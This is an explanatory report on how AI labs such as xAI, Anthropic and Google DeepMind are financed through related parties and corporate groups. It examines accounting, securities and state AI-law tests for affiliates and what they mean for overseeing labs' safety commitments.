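# Related-party financing of AI labs inside corporate groups, and what it means for safety oversight

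## What related-party financing is and which AI labs depend on it

A subsidiary of the AI lab xAI leases computing equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners under three leases. Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on the board of xAI's parent, the rocket company SpaceX. The leases require payments of about $20.2 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company sold shares to the public.

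Related-party financing is money, credit or equipment that a company obtains from a person or company close enough to it, through ownership, control or management, to influence the terms. The practice is legal and common in most industries. A simple example is a parent company lending to its subsidiary. AI labs rely on it heavily because few of them can pay for compute (the chips, data centres and running time that models need) from their own sales. Between April and June 2026, the division of SpaceX that used to be xAI took in $2.56 billion of revenue and spent $15.8 billion on capital equipment, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Whoever covers a gap of that size acquires an interest in what the lab does next.

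### Companies, affiliates and related parties

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. It holds its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, and its creditors ordinarily cannot collect from its shareholders. The same rule applies when the company is a subsidiary, meaning that a parent company controls it. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed the Valor leases, which means it has promised to pay if the lessee does not. Without that guarantee, Valor would have a claim only on the company that signed the lease.

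Control means the power to direct a company's decisions, usually through votes or the right to appoint its board, though the exact test varies from law to law. A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. A parent and all the companies it controls make up a group. Until February 2026, SpaceX and xAI had no common corporate parent, but Elon Musk controlled both, so they were affiliates but not part of the same group.

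"Related party" is the wider term because it includes individuals and people with influence but no control. The policy SpaceX drew up for its stock market listing covers every director and executive officer, every holder of more than 5% of a class of its common stock, and the close family and household of each. Dealings with any of them above $120,000 go to the board's audit committee, except some the policy approves in advance. The policy covers Gracias as a director. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that he also controls a 4% economic stake in SpaceX through various funds, the second-largest disclosed after Musk's.

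Tesla is harder to classify. Musk is its chief executive and owned about 20% of it in November 2025, so whether it is an affiliate of SpaceX depends on the test of control. SpaceX disclosed its dealings with Tesla as related-party dealings either way. Arm's-length terms are those that two unconnected parties would have agreed. SpaceX stated that its own commercial agreements with Tesla were at least as favourable to it as those generally available to unaffiliated companies. It gave no such assurance about xAI's purchases from Tesla, which were larger, at $506 million in 2025 against $147 million for SpaceX itself. When Tesla staff fly on SpaceX's aircraft, the two companies agree the rates between themselves, within federal aviation rules. These disclosures don't show whether xAI paid too much or too little. Underpaying can matter as much as overpaying for safety oversight, because a lab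 that gets compute cheaply from an affiliate will struggle to replace it elsewhere.

A safety commitment is a lab's public or legally required promise about testing, securing, limiting or halting its models. Some labs make these promises voluntarily, and California and New York also require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. Like a lease, such a promise ordinarily binds only the company that makes it. Valor could ask for a guarantee from higher up the group before it handed over the equipment, but the public, which safety commitments are meant to protect, takes no part in any such negotiation.

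### Four structures

Leading labs fall into roughly four arrangements, which differ in who holds control and in how much an outsider can see.

Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is a unit of Meta Platforms and publishes no accounts of its own. In its 2025 results, Meta divided the company into two segments, one for its apps and one for headsets and glasses, and neither corresponds to the lab. Meta funds the lab through an internal budget. Because a company cannot make a contract with itself, there is no contract to disclose and no price to compare with the market. This is the least transparent arrangement financially, but it has one advantage for an overseer. A promise by the lab is a promise by Meta, so the overseer doesn't need to work out which company is bound by it.

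More is public about Google DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company that Google bought in 2014 and is now part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. British law requires it to file annual accounts on a public register, so anyone can read what it earned and what it spent on staff. However, it has earned its revenue by doing research for other parts of Alphabet, so the group sets its income. The legal company is also smaller than the lab, because Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by combining DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team based largely in the United States. Private British companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file, so in December 2026 the latest accounts anyone could expect to find were those for 2025.

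xAI has gone the other way, from a company in its own right to a division of a listed one. SpaceX now reports by consolidation, which means that it presents the whole group as a single company and leaves out dealings between its members. What remains visible of the former xAI is a line in SpaceX's segment reporting, the breakdown of results by type of business. Even so, the line is informative. The division's operating loss was $1.25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Engadget reported, and it accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion that the whole group spent on capital equipment, according to Fortune (2026). But the segment is a poor proxy for the lab. Its revenue had more than tripled in a year, and SpaceX put most of the increase down to agreements under which other companies, Anthropic and Google among them, use its data centres. Rent from competitors therefore sits in the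 same total as whatever the division earns from its own chatbot, Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic belong to no larger company, and their suppliers fund them without controlling them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%, while a non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

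Anthropic's case is easier to examine because the company went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its contracts. At listing, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of the directors. Under a test that counts only votes, Amazon and Google would have no power over Anthropic.

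Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which take a fee on each sale. In its prospectus, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors.

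Some of the money also comes with conditions. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found that the contracts let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and make Amazon's funding depend on milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, along with other passages. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on chips, and Anthropic can never draw that sum as cash.

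The large Chinese developers resemble Meta more than Anthropic. Alibaba and Tencent, both publicly listed, build their models in-house and finance them from their other businesses, so outsiders have to infer the cost from group accounts. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does the same, but it is private and publishes even less.

These categories overlap. Google is DeepMind's parent, a shareholder in Anthropic, an investor in SpaceX and a customer of SpaceX's data centres, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. A lab can also depend on another company without any ownership link. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, the parent of a direct competitor, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). From early 2027 either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX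 could therefore soon withdraw a substantial part of Anthropic's compute, although no definition of a corporate group would include both companies.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both companies. The purchase put a lab and a large social network under one owner, with the lab able to use the network's posts and reach its users. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, including X.

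SpaceX treated both mergers as transactions between companies under common control, so it restated its earlier accounts as though xAI and X had already been part of it. This method is standard, but it means SpaceX's 2025 figures already include those of xAI and X. A reader therefore cannot see what the rocket business took on simply by comparing the accounts from before and after the merger.

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026. In its preliminary prospectus, it proposed to sell about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, for a total of roughly $75 billion. The listing changed what outsiders can learn about the group, but Musk kept control because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. SpaceX calculated that he would keep 82.4% of the votes. That makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent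 directors or a wholly independent pay committee.

Tesla nearly merged with SpaceX as well. On 20 October 2026 Musk called a merger of the two companies "a good idea" and disclosed that both boards had set up special committees to explore one. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the September quarter also mentioned the evaluation of a possible combination. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that the talks ended on 7 December because the committees could not agree on terms, above all on what each company was worth. Both committees excluded Musk, and the deal would have needed the approval of a majority of all Tesla shares. Musk controls only about a fifth of Tesla's votes, so he could not settle the matter himself, and the price met real resistance.

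Because SpaceX and Tesla remain separate companies, they still have to disclose xAI's purchases from Tesla, which helps oversight. Had Tesla joined the group, consolidation would have removed those purchases from the accounts as internal dealings.

### The two questions that follow

Dependence on related parties affects whether a lab can credibly promise to halt a model that proves dangerous. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon minimum payments during a halt, and lost revenue could put some of Google's funding at risk. But Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a short halt would not ruin it. Mowshowitz also read the filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The filing does not show how much of that reluctance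 comes from the company's obligations to suppliers and how much from its view of competition. xAI is a division of SpaceX and has no board or shareholders with the power to resist it, so xAI's promise to halt would hold only as long as SpaceX's management agreed to leave expensive equipment idle.

The second question is how an outsider can find out who is responsible when a commitment fails. With xAI, the candidates include the subsidiary that leases the chips, the company that develops Grok, SpaceX as the parent of both, and Musk, who controls the parent. The law treats each as a separate person. A contract may bind one, a safety statute may bind another, and a third may have made the decision that caused the failure. Sorting out those roles first requires a defensible way to decide which companies belong to the group.

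## Deciding which companies count as one group

Accountants, securities regulators and state legislatures draw the boundary of a group in different places because they use it for different purposes. Accountants need to know whose debts and profits belong in one set of accounts, while securities regulators want shareholders to learn of deals in which an insider has a stake. California and New York use the boundary to decide whether a lab is large enough for their stricter AI rules. European law has another concept, the undertaking, under which authorities can treat several companies as a single business when they calculate a fine. Nobody designed these tests to show whether a lab can keep a safety commitment, so overseers have to use them knowing what each one leaves out.

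The choice of test hardly matters for Meta or Google DeepMind, because the parent company owns the whole lab. It matters a great deal for xAI, because an individual is at the top of the structure and his holdings differ widely between companies.

### Musk's votes and shares

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. In the ownership table of its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX credited Musk with 849 million Class A shares and 5,569 million Class B shares, most of them in trusts for which he is trustee. Together they give him 84.4% of the votes after the offering. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX put his share of the votes at 82.4%. That figure excludes 350 million shares he could acquire by exercising options and uses slightly different share totals.

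Musk's 84.4% of the votes understates his control of SpaceX. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. Musk has 93.6% of Class B, and nobody can remove him as chief executive or chairman without a majority of that class. Even if SpaceX issued enough Class A shares to push him below half of all votes, he would still choose most of the board. In practice, his share of the votes falls slowly. SpaceX bought the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, and The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) estimates that the deal reduced his voting power by less than one percentage point.

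Musk's stake in Tesla is much smaller, at just under 20% in June 2026 according to The Motley Fool. Tesla and SpaceX have little ownership in common apart from Musk. Tesla holds about 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of the total.

### Accounting control

Under ASC 810, the US standard on consolidation, a company generally consolidates another when it owns more than 50% of the voting shares, directly or through subsidiaries. SpaceX runs its AI business through a wholly owned subsidiary, listed in Google's company profile of SpaceX as SpaceXAI, so xAI and X are both part of its group.

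Voting rights are a poor guide to who controls a company that exists to do one job under contracts written in advance. ASC 810 therefore has a second test, for "variable interest entities". A company is one of these if, for example, its shareholders have put in too little money for it to operate without further support, or if they lack the power to direct it. Another company must consolidate the entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and an exposure to losses or gains that could be significant to the entity. Neither part has a percentage threshold. Control by contract is common among the Chinese developers. Alibaba and Tencent consolidate operating companies in which they own no shares, so an overseer who worked only from share registers would leave those companies out.

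The second test could also matter for xAI's leases from Valor. Suppose Valor keeps the computing equipment in a company whose only business is leasing it to xAI. SpaceX might have to consolidate that company if SpaceX decided what happened to the equipment and bore much of the risk, for instance by promising to make up any shortfall in the chips' resale value. Guaranteeing only the rent would probably not be enough. The related-party section of SpaceX's prospectus covers the payments and the guarantee, but not who bears the resale risk.

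Under IFRS 10, the international standard used in most large economies outside the United States, an investor controls a company when it has power over the company, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns. An investor can have control with less than half the votes. In one of the standard's worked examples, an investor with 48% has control because thousands of small shareholders own the rest. In another, an investor with 35% does not, because 75% of the votes were cast at recent meetings and 35% is less than half of that. By the same arithmetic, Musk, with 20% of Tesla, could pass an ordinary resolution alone only if turnout fell below 40%.

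Neither standard would put SpaceX and Tesla into one set of accounts, even if Musk plainly controlled both, because consolidation starts from a parent company and Musk is an individual. The same rule kept xAI out of SpaceX's accounts until the two companies merged in February 2026. The merger brought xAI into those accounts, although Musk was in charge of both businesses before and after it.

When two companies merge, accountants recognise that an individual can have common control of both. The usual US test is that one person, a close family, or shareholders with a written voting agreement hold more than half the votes in each company. SpaceX treated its merger with xAI as meeting that test, but a merger with Tesla would have failed it if only Musk's own votes were counted.

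### Related-party disclosure

ASC 850, the US accounting standard on related parties, covers many more parties than the consolidation rules do. They include affiliates, owners of more than 10% of the voting interests, directors and senior managers, and the immediate families of those owners and managers. The standard also covers any party with significant influence over a company's management or policies, where one side "might be prevented from fully pursuing its own separate interests". This wording is the closest in these tests to an overseer's concern, because a lab in that position may also be unable to keep its own promises. Tesla is a related party of SpaceX through Musk, and Valor is one through Gracias.

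The international equivalent, IAS 24, has more explicit rules that lead to the same result. A company is related to SpaceX if the person who controls SpaceX also has significant influence over that company or belongs to its key management. Tesla qualifies because Musk is its chief executive. A company is also related if one of SpaceX's directors controls it, so Valor qualifies if Gracias controls the firm, which he founded and runs. Sharing a director is not enough, so Donald Harrison's seat on SpaceX's board would not by itself make Google a related party. SpaceX reports under US standards, so IAS 24 is only a comparison in its case, but Tencent does report under the international standards.

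SpaceX's prospectus also had to satisfy Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 404 has the same $120,000 threshold as SpaceX's own policy and covers nearly the same related persons: directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and their immediate families. A company must describe any transaction above the threshold if it takes part and a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. Tesla's stake in SpaceX is far too small to make Tesla a related person. Its contracts appear in the prospectus because Musk is a related person with a material interest in Tesla. Under the rule, an interest doesn't count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, or from related persons' combined ownership of less than 10% of that company, but Musk runs Tesla and owns about 20%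 of it.

The low dollar threshold makes Item 404 useful for finding companies an overseer might not think to ask about. SpaceX's list includes Musk Industries, which leases property to xAI, as well as a tunnelling company, a security firm and an aircraft maintenance business, all owned by Musk or affiliated with him. The rule is less useful for finding investors without votes. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic would not by themselves meet the 5% threshold in Item 404 or the 10% threshold in ASC 850.

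### Is Tesla an affiliate?

California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, including through intermediaries. Neither law defines control. New York's definition of a person includes an individual, so Musk can be the common controller. It also includes a group of people acting in concert. SpaceX and X are clearly affiliates of xAI. Valor appears not to be. Gracias has one of eight board seats and less than 1% of the votes at SpaceX, and nothing in SpaceX's disclosures suggests that Musk controls Valor. Bloomberg Law describes Gracias as a longtime Musk ally who has also been involved with Tesla, but an alliance alone would not make Valor an affiliate.

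Tesla's status is arguable because a court would have to choose a meaning for "control". It would probably look to federal securities rules, which define an affiliate in nearly identical terms. Those rules set no minimum ownership percentage and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or other means.

Under that meaning, there is a serious case for including Tesla. Musk is its chief executive, a director and its largest shareholder. Some executives have worked for both Tesla and SpaceX for years, and the companies also pool other resources and have joint projects worth billions of dollars, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a Delaware court also found that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, had controlled Tesla in the negotiation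 of his 2018 pay award. The state's supreme court later overturned the remedy, which restored the award. But the finding covered only that transaction, and Tesla has since reincorporated in Texas.

The failed merger is the best evidence against treating Tesla and SpaceX as one group. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that Tesla said its special committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX. But the talks ended without a deal, according to a securities filing cited in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026). In June, legal experts had told The Business Times that shareholders who objected to a merger could do little about it. Musk said in early 2024 that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes, which suggests that he did not consider his existing stake secure.

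The breakdown shows that Tesla could refuse Musk's largest proposal when he was absent and lawyers were monitoring the process. It is weaker evidence about routine matters that no special committee reviews, such as lending staff or pricing a supply contract. Tesla's loan documents don't settle the point either. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up*, found that $30 billion of credit agreements signed in September define a merger with a company Musk controls and name the trusts through which he holds SpaceX. Those clauses concern his control of SpaceX, which nobody disputes.

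In the table below, the accounting and securities tests start from SpaceX because it is the reporting company. The state AI laws start from xAI as the developer of Grok.

| Test and threshold | SpaceX | xAI | X | Tesla | Valor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC 810: over 50% of votes, or power plus significant exposure | Parent | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside by ownership; a leasing vehicle would depend on its contracts |
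| IFRS 10: power, variable returns and a link between them | Parent | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside by ownership; a leasing vehicle would depend on its contracts |
| ASC 850: control, over 10% of votes, management role or significant influence | Reporting company | Related, but dealings drop out of group accounts | Related, but dealings drop out of group accounts | Related through Musk | Related through Gracias |
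| IAS 24: control, significant influence or key management role | Reporting company | Related, but dealings drop out of group accounts | Related, but dealings drop out of group accounts | Related through Musk | Related if Gracias controls it |
| Item 404: over $120,000 and a related person's material interest | Reporting company | Part of the reporting company | Part of the reporting company | Disclosed through Musk | Disclosed through Gracias |
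| SB 53 and RAISE Act: control or common control, undefined | Affiliate | Developer | Affiliate | Arguable | Not an affiliate on the known facts |

Despite its leases to xAI, Valor is outside the group under the affiliate test, but every disclosure test covers it. An overseer who asked xAI only about its affiliates would miss Valor. It is safer to keep two lists, one of companies under the same control as the lab and one of other related parties that supply or fund it, and to note beside each name the test used to include it and the date. Tesla belongs on the first list, marked as disputed, when the list is used to decide whom to ask about. To impose a legal duty on that basis, an overseer would need to prove control.

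### What counting affiliates' revenue achieves

California and New York apply their rules to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have further duties, such as publishing a frontier AI framework.

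Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich group from escaping the stricter rules by housing its lab in a company that sells very little. A lab with $20 million of revenue that has trained a model above the computing threshold is not large on its own, but it is if its parent earns $10 billion. xAI easily qualifies as large because SpaceX's restated accounts show $18.7 billion of revenue for 2025, about 37 times the revenue threshold. SpaceX's revenue would have counted even before the February 2026 merger, because Musk already controlled both companies. Tesla's disputed status therefore does not affect whether these laws treat xAI as large.

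The method counts only affiliates, so a lab that depends on a large technology company's money and chips can stay below the revenue threshold if that company doesn't control it. The laws also add up revenue across affiliates but don't clearly do the same for computing power. The 10^26 test applies to the compute used by the person who trained the model or initiated the training. If one subsidiary trained a model and another continued the work, a regulator might have to argue that a single company, perhaps the parent, had initiated the whole run.

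When an affiliate's revenue makes a lab count as large, the resulting duties fall only on the lab. If SpaceX's launch revenue brings xAI within the stricter rules, xAI must publish a framework and comply with it, but counting that revenue does not oblige SpaceX to pay for the safety work or to refrain from interfering with xAI's safety staff. The same is true of X and Tesla unless they develop frontier models themselves.

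### New York's ownership list

From 1 January 2027, New York will also require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. Section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, requires them to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

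If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the previous five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only current beneficial owners of 50% or more. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 therefore seems to have moved xAI to the less demanding rule before the law took effect.

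The statute does not define "interest". At SpaceX, Musk will appear on the list New York receives if the word means votes, but he may not if it means shares. His 849 million Class A and 5,569 million Class B shares come to 6,419 million. After the offering there were 7,488 million Class A and 5,603 million Class B shares, or 13,441 million including his 350 million option shares. He therefore has 47.8% of the shares, just under the threshold. Each Class B share carries ten votes, which gives him 56,540 million of 67,016 million votes, or the 84.4% stated in the prospectus.

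His share of the equity has probably fallen since. SpaceX had 13,581 million shares outstanding on 15 October 2026, so Musk would have had about 46% if his holding had not changed. The June figure also includes 1,302 million restricted shares that he can vote but that vest only if he meets performance and other conditions. Without those and the options, his stake after the offering was about 40%.

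The 5% rule has the same problem. Valor's funds held 503 million shares before the offering, out of 6,933 million Class A and 5,603 million Class B. That is 7.3% of Class A but only 4.0% of all shares, which is below the 5% needed for the list. Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026) reports that Alphabet disclosed a holding of roughly 551 million shares in August. However, SpaceX's June table of holders above 5% of a voting class did not include Alphabet. The next table compares all three holders using the share totals after the offering.

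| Holder | All shares | Class A shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 47.8% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| Valor's funds | 3.8% | 6.7% | Under 1% |
| Alphabet | 4.2% | 7.4% | Under 1% |

Lowering New York's threshold from 50% to 5% would add only Musk to the list if the state measured interest by all shares or by votes. Valor and Alphabet would appear only if it looked at each class of shares separately, as the SEC does.

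The two rules are also hard to apply together because both refer to an interest in the developer. If the developer is the xAI subsidiary, its direct owner is SpaceX, with 100%, and a filing that named only SpaceX might satisfy the 50% rule without giving the state any new information. But a wholly owned subsidiary is closely held, so the 5% rule, read literally, could apply to xAI as well, even though its parent is listed. That reading would also cover xAI's large outside investors from before the merger. It may not be what the legislature intended, since it would leave the 50% rule with little effect.

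The same ambiguity arises at Anthropic, which has no parent. Anthropic is publicly traded, so the 50% rule applies. The list would include the co-founders' company if the 50% is measured by votes on general matters, of which it has 50.1%, but not if it is measured by shares. Amazon and Google each hold far less than half of the shares, so they would not be listed under the 50% rule measured that way, but both would be listed under a 5% rule.

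A reasonable defence of the higher threshold for listed companies is that federal law already requires holders of more than 5% of a voting class to disclose their stakes. But this disclosure depends on holders filing on time. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) announced an amended complaint alleging that Musk and the trust failed to file on time after the trust built up a stake in Twitter in 2022. The SEC also filed a proposed final judgment against the trust, which holds most of Musk's SpaceX shares.

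New York could fix much of this without new legislation. The office decides the statement's form and required contents, so it could ask every developer for each holder's percentage of all shares, of each share class and of the votes, up to the person at the top.

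## Tracing money and computing power between affiliates

Once an overseer has listed a lab's affiliates and other related parties, the overseer traces what each one gives the lab and receives in return. The overseer first lists the channels through which support can pass, then finds where companies disclose each one, compares both parties' figures for the same dealings, and finally works out what consolidation has removed. Starting from the lab's own payments would be quicker, but it would miss support that nobody billed for. Such support is still an intra-group transfer, which means any money, compute, data, models, staff or access to users passing between members of one group, whether or not anyone pays.

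### The channels and where companies disclose them

| Channel | What the lab gets | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Cash for new shares | Both companies' notes on shares and investments | Tesla's investment in xAI |
| Loan | Cash it must repay | Debt notes; balances with group companies in a subsidiary's accounts | Alphabet's loans to DeepMind |
| Guarantee | Better credit, but no cash | Related-party disclosures; notes on commitments | SpaceX's guarantee of the Valor leases |
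| Lease | Use of equipment | Lease and debt notes; related-party disclosures | Valor's computing equipment |
| Purchase | Goods or services, sometimes on credit | Related-party disclosures of buyer and seller | xAI's batteries from Tesla |
| Unbilled compute | Running time on the group's chips | Usually nowhere; the overseer has to estimate it | Grok's use of SpaceX's data centres |

A guarantee moves no cash, so an overseer who only adds up payments will record it as zero, even if the lab could not have obtained the equipment without it. A company that buys shares in a lab funds the lab only if the shares are new, because money paid for existing shares goes to the investor who sells them. In 2025 SpaceX spent $600 million on 11.8 million xAI shares, all from an existing shareholder, so the purchase gave xAI no cash.

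The disclosure may also be in a different document from the one a reader would open first. Tesla filed its annual report for 2025 on 29 January 2026 without the items on share ownership and related-party transactions, and covered them in a later amendment (Tesla, 2026). American rules allow this.

### Comparing both sides: xAI and Tesla

xAI's purchases from Tesla are a good case for comparing two sets of figures, because SpaceX and Tesla both report to the SEC. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX disclosed that xAI obtained goods and services worth $191 million from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million between January and April 2026. In April alone xAI bought $269 million of Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that Tesla makes for power grids and large sites such as data centres. Very little went the other way. xAI earned $2 million from Tesla in 2025, and Tesla spent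 a further $4 million on advertising on X.

Tesla's accounts record its revenue from selling Megapacks to SpaceX. This revenue was $405 million in the first half of 2026, including $318 million in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $405 Million in SpaceX Megapack Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $729 Million in SpaceX Receivables as Directors Review Ties* (2026) puts the total at $626 million by the end of September. These figures imply revenue of $87 million in the first quarter and $221 million in the third.

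| 2026 | Purchases from Tesla, from SpaceX's prospectus | Megapack revenue from SpaceX, from Tesla's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $38 million at most | $87 million |
| April to June | $269 million of Megapacks in April; the disclosure ends there | $318 million |
| July to September | After the prospectus | $221 million |

Tesla's figures for the first quarter don't match the buyer's. Excluding April's Megapacks, xAI's purchases over the four months come to $34 million, and SpaceX's own purchases add $4 million. Tesla recorded $87 million of Megapack revenue in the first three of those months, at least $49 million more than those purchases combined.

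The most likely explanation for the gap is that the two companies record the same sale at different times. A buyer can record a battery when it arrives, while the seller may wait until the customer has accepted the installation. If so, xAI's purchases in an earlier period should exceed Tesla's revenue for that period by a similar amount. An overseer can check this by asking both companies for a dated list of deliveries. If the dates don't account for the gap, there must be another explanation, such as a difference in which contracts each company counts.

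At the end of September SpaceX owed Tesla $729 million, about 16% of the $4.64 billion of customer debts in Tesla's quarterly report. This is easy to mistake for a large loan to an affiliate of Musk's, but EconoTimes found that $588 million of it related to Megapacks that Tesla had not yet delivered. Tesla had billed SpaceX for reaching production milestones and for reserving factory capacity, and since it still had the batteries, it was not giving SpaceX credit on them. The remaining $141 million is about two months of sales to SpaceX at the third-quarter rate, which ordinary payment terms could explain.

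Tesla also invested $2 billion directly in xAI in early 2026, and the February merger converted its xAI shares into SpaceX shares. At SpaceX's expected offering price of $135, the 19 million shares Tesla held in May would have been worth about $2.56 billion. Over nine months, Tesla earned $626 million in revenue from the lab's parent. These amounts don't establish that Tesla was paying for its own sales, since xAI was buying from Tesla on a large scale well before the investment. An overseer should still record the investment and the revenue together, because a supplier that is also a shareholder has two reasons to keep the lab running.

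### What consolidation removes

Suppose a group has two companies. Cloud owns data centres, and Lab trains models. In one year Cloud earns $200 million from outside customers and spends $180 million. Lab earns $30 million from outside customers and spends $50 million on staff and other costs. Cloud also bills Lab $100 million for compute.

| $ million | Cloud | Lab | Group accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
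| Revenue from outside customers | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Compute bill | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Other costs | −180 | −50 | −230 |
| Profit or loss | 120 | −120 | 0 |

The $100 million appears as revenue in Cloud's accounts and as a cost in Lab's, and consolidation cancels one against the other. If Lab had not paid by the end of the year, the debt would also disappear from the consolidated accounts, because Cloud's claim and Lab's obligation cancel out. Accountants do this so that a group can't inflate its revenue by selling to itself.

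Now suppose Cloud doesn't bill Lab. Cloud's profit falls to $20 million and Lab's loss shrinks to $20 million, but every total in the last column stays the same. So nobody can tell from the group accounts alone whether Lab paid the full price, a token price or nothing. Lab depends on Cloud equally in each case, because on its own it would have to find $100 million a year for compute.

Segment reporting can recover some of this information, but only for dealings between segments. SpaceX's data centres, Grok and X are all in its AI segment, which it now calls Super Intelligence. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) describes the segment's revenue as including computing capacity leased to Anthropic, Google, Grok and X. Payments from Anthropic and Google count as revenue, but Grok and X are SpaceX's own products, so any charge to them would cancel out before the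 segment's figures were published.

Dealings between segments may also leave little trace. According to The Primer Desk, an anonymous guide to SpaceX's filings, the rocket segment earns revenue only from outside customers, so it records no sale when it launches SpaceX's own Starlink communications satellites. The profits of the rocket and Starlink segments then depend on how SpaceX divides the cost of those launches.

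SpaceX's restatement of its earlier accounts also changed how some past dealings are described. In 2025, SpaceX bought $600 million of xAI shares as an investment in a separate company. The restated accounts treat that purchase as a company buying back its own shares. To study support for xAI before February 2026, an overseer needs the accounts that xAI kept at the time.

An overseer with legal power to demand documents can use better records than the published accounts. A consolidated group will normally have a schedule of the internal bills and debts it eliminated from its accounts, because finance staff have to identify them first. That schedule will not include compute that nobody billed. To trace that compute, the overseer needs usage logs from the data centres, which record which team ran which jobs, on how many chips and for how long.

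### The Valor leases

The three leases described in SpaceX's prospectus require payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million over their terms. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid $885 million of this in 2025 and $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026, leaving about $17.4 billion. At the early 2026 rate of $479 million a month, paying the rest would take about three more years. The payments cover Valor's financing charges as well as the equipment, so they overstate what the chips cost.

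SpaceX's disclosure doesn't make clear whether the parent company or a subsidiary guarantees the leases. A guarantee from the parent would let Valor claim against the company that owns the whole group. If the guarantor is a holding company within the former xAI, Valor may have no claim on Starlink's profits, and the guarantee adds much less to the lab's credit. An overseer should ask which company guarantees each lease.

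World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that SpaceX treated some of the Valor transactions as failed sale-and-leasebacks. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back, to get cash immediately while still using the equipment. The sale "fails" when accountants conclude that the seller never gave up control of the equipment. The transaction is still legally valid and the rent is still due, but the seller records the investor's money as a loan.

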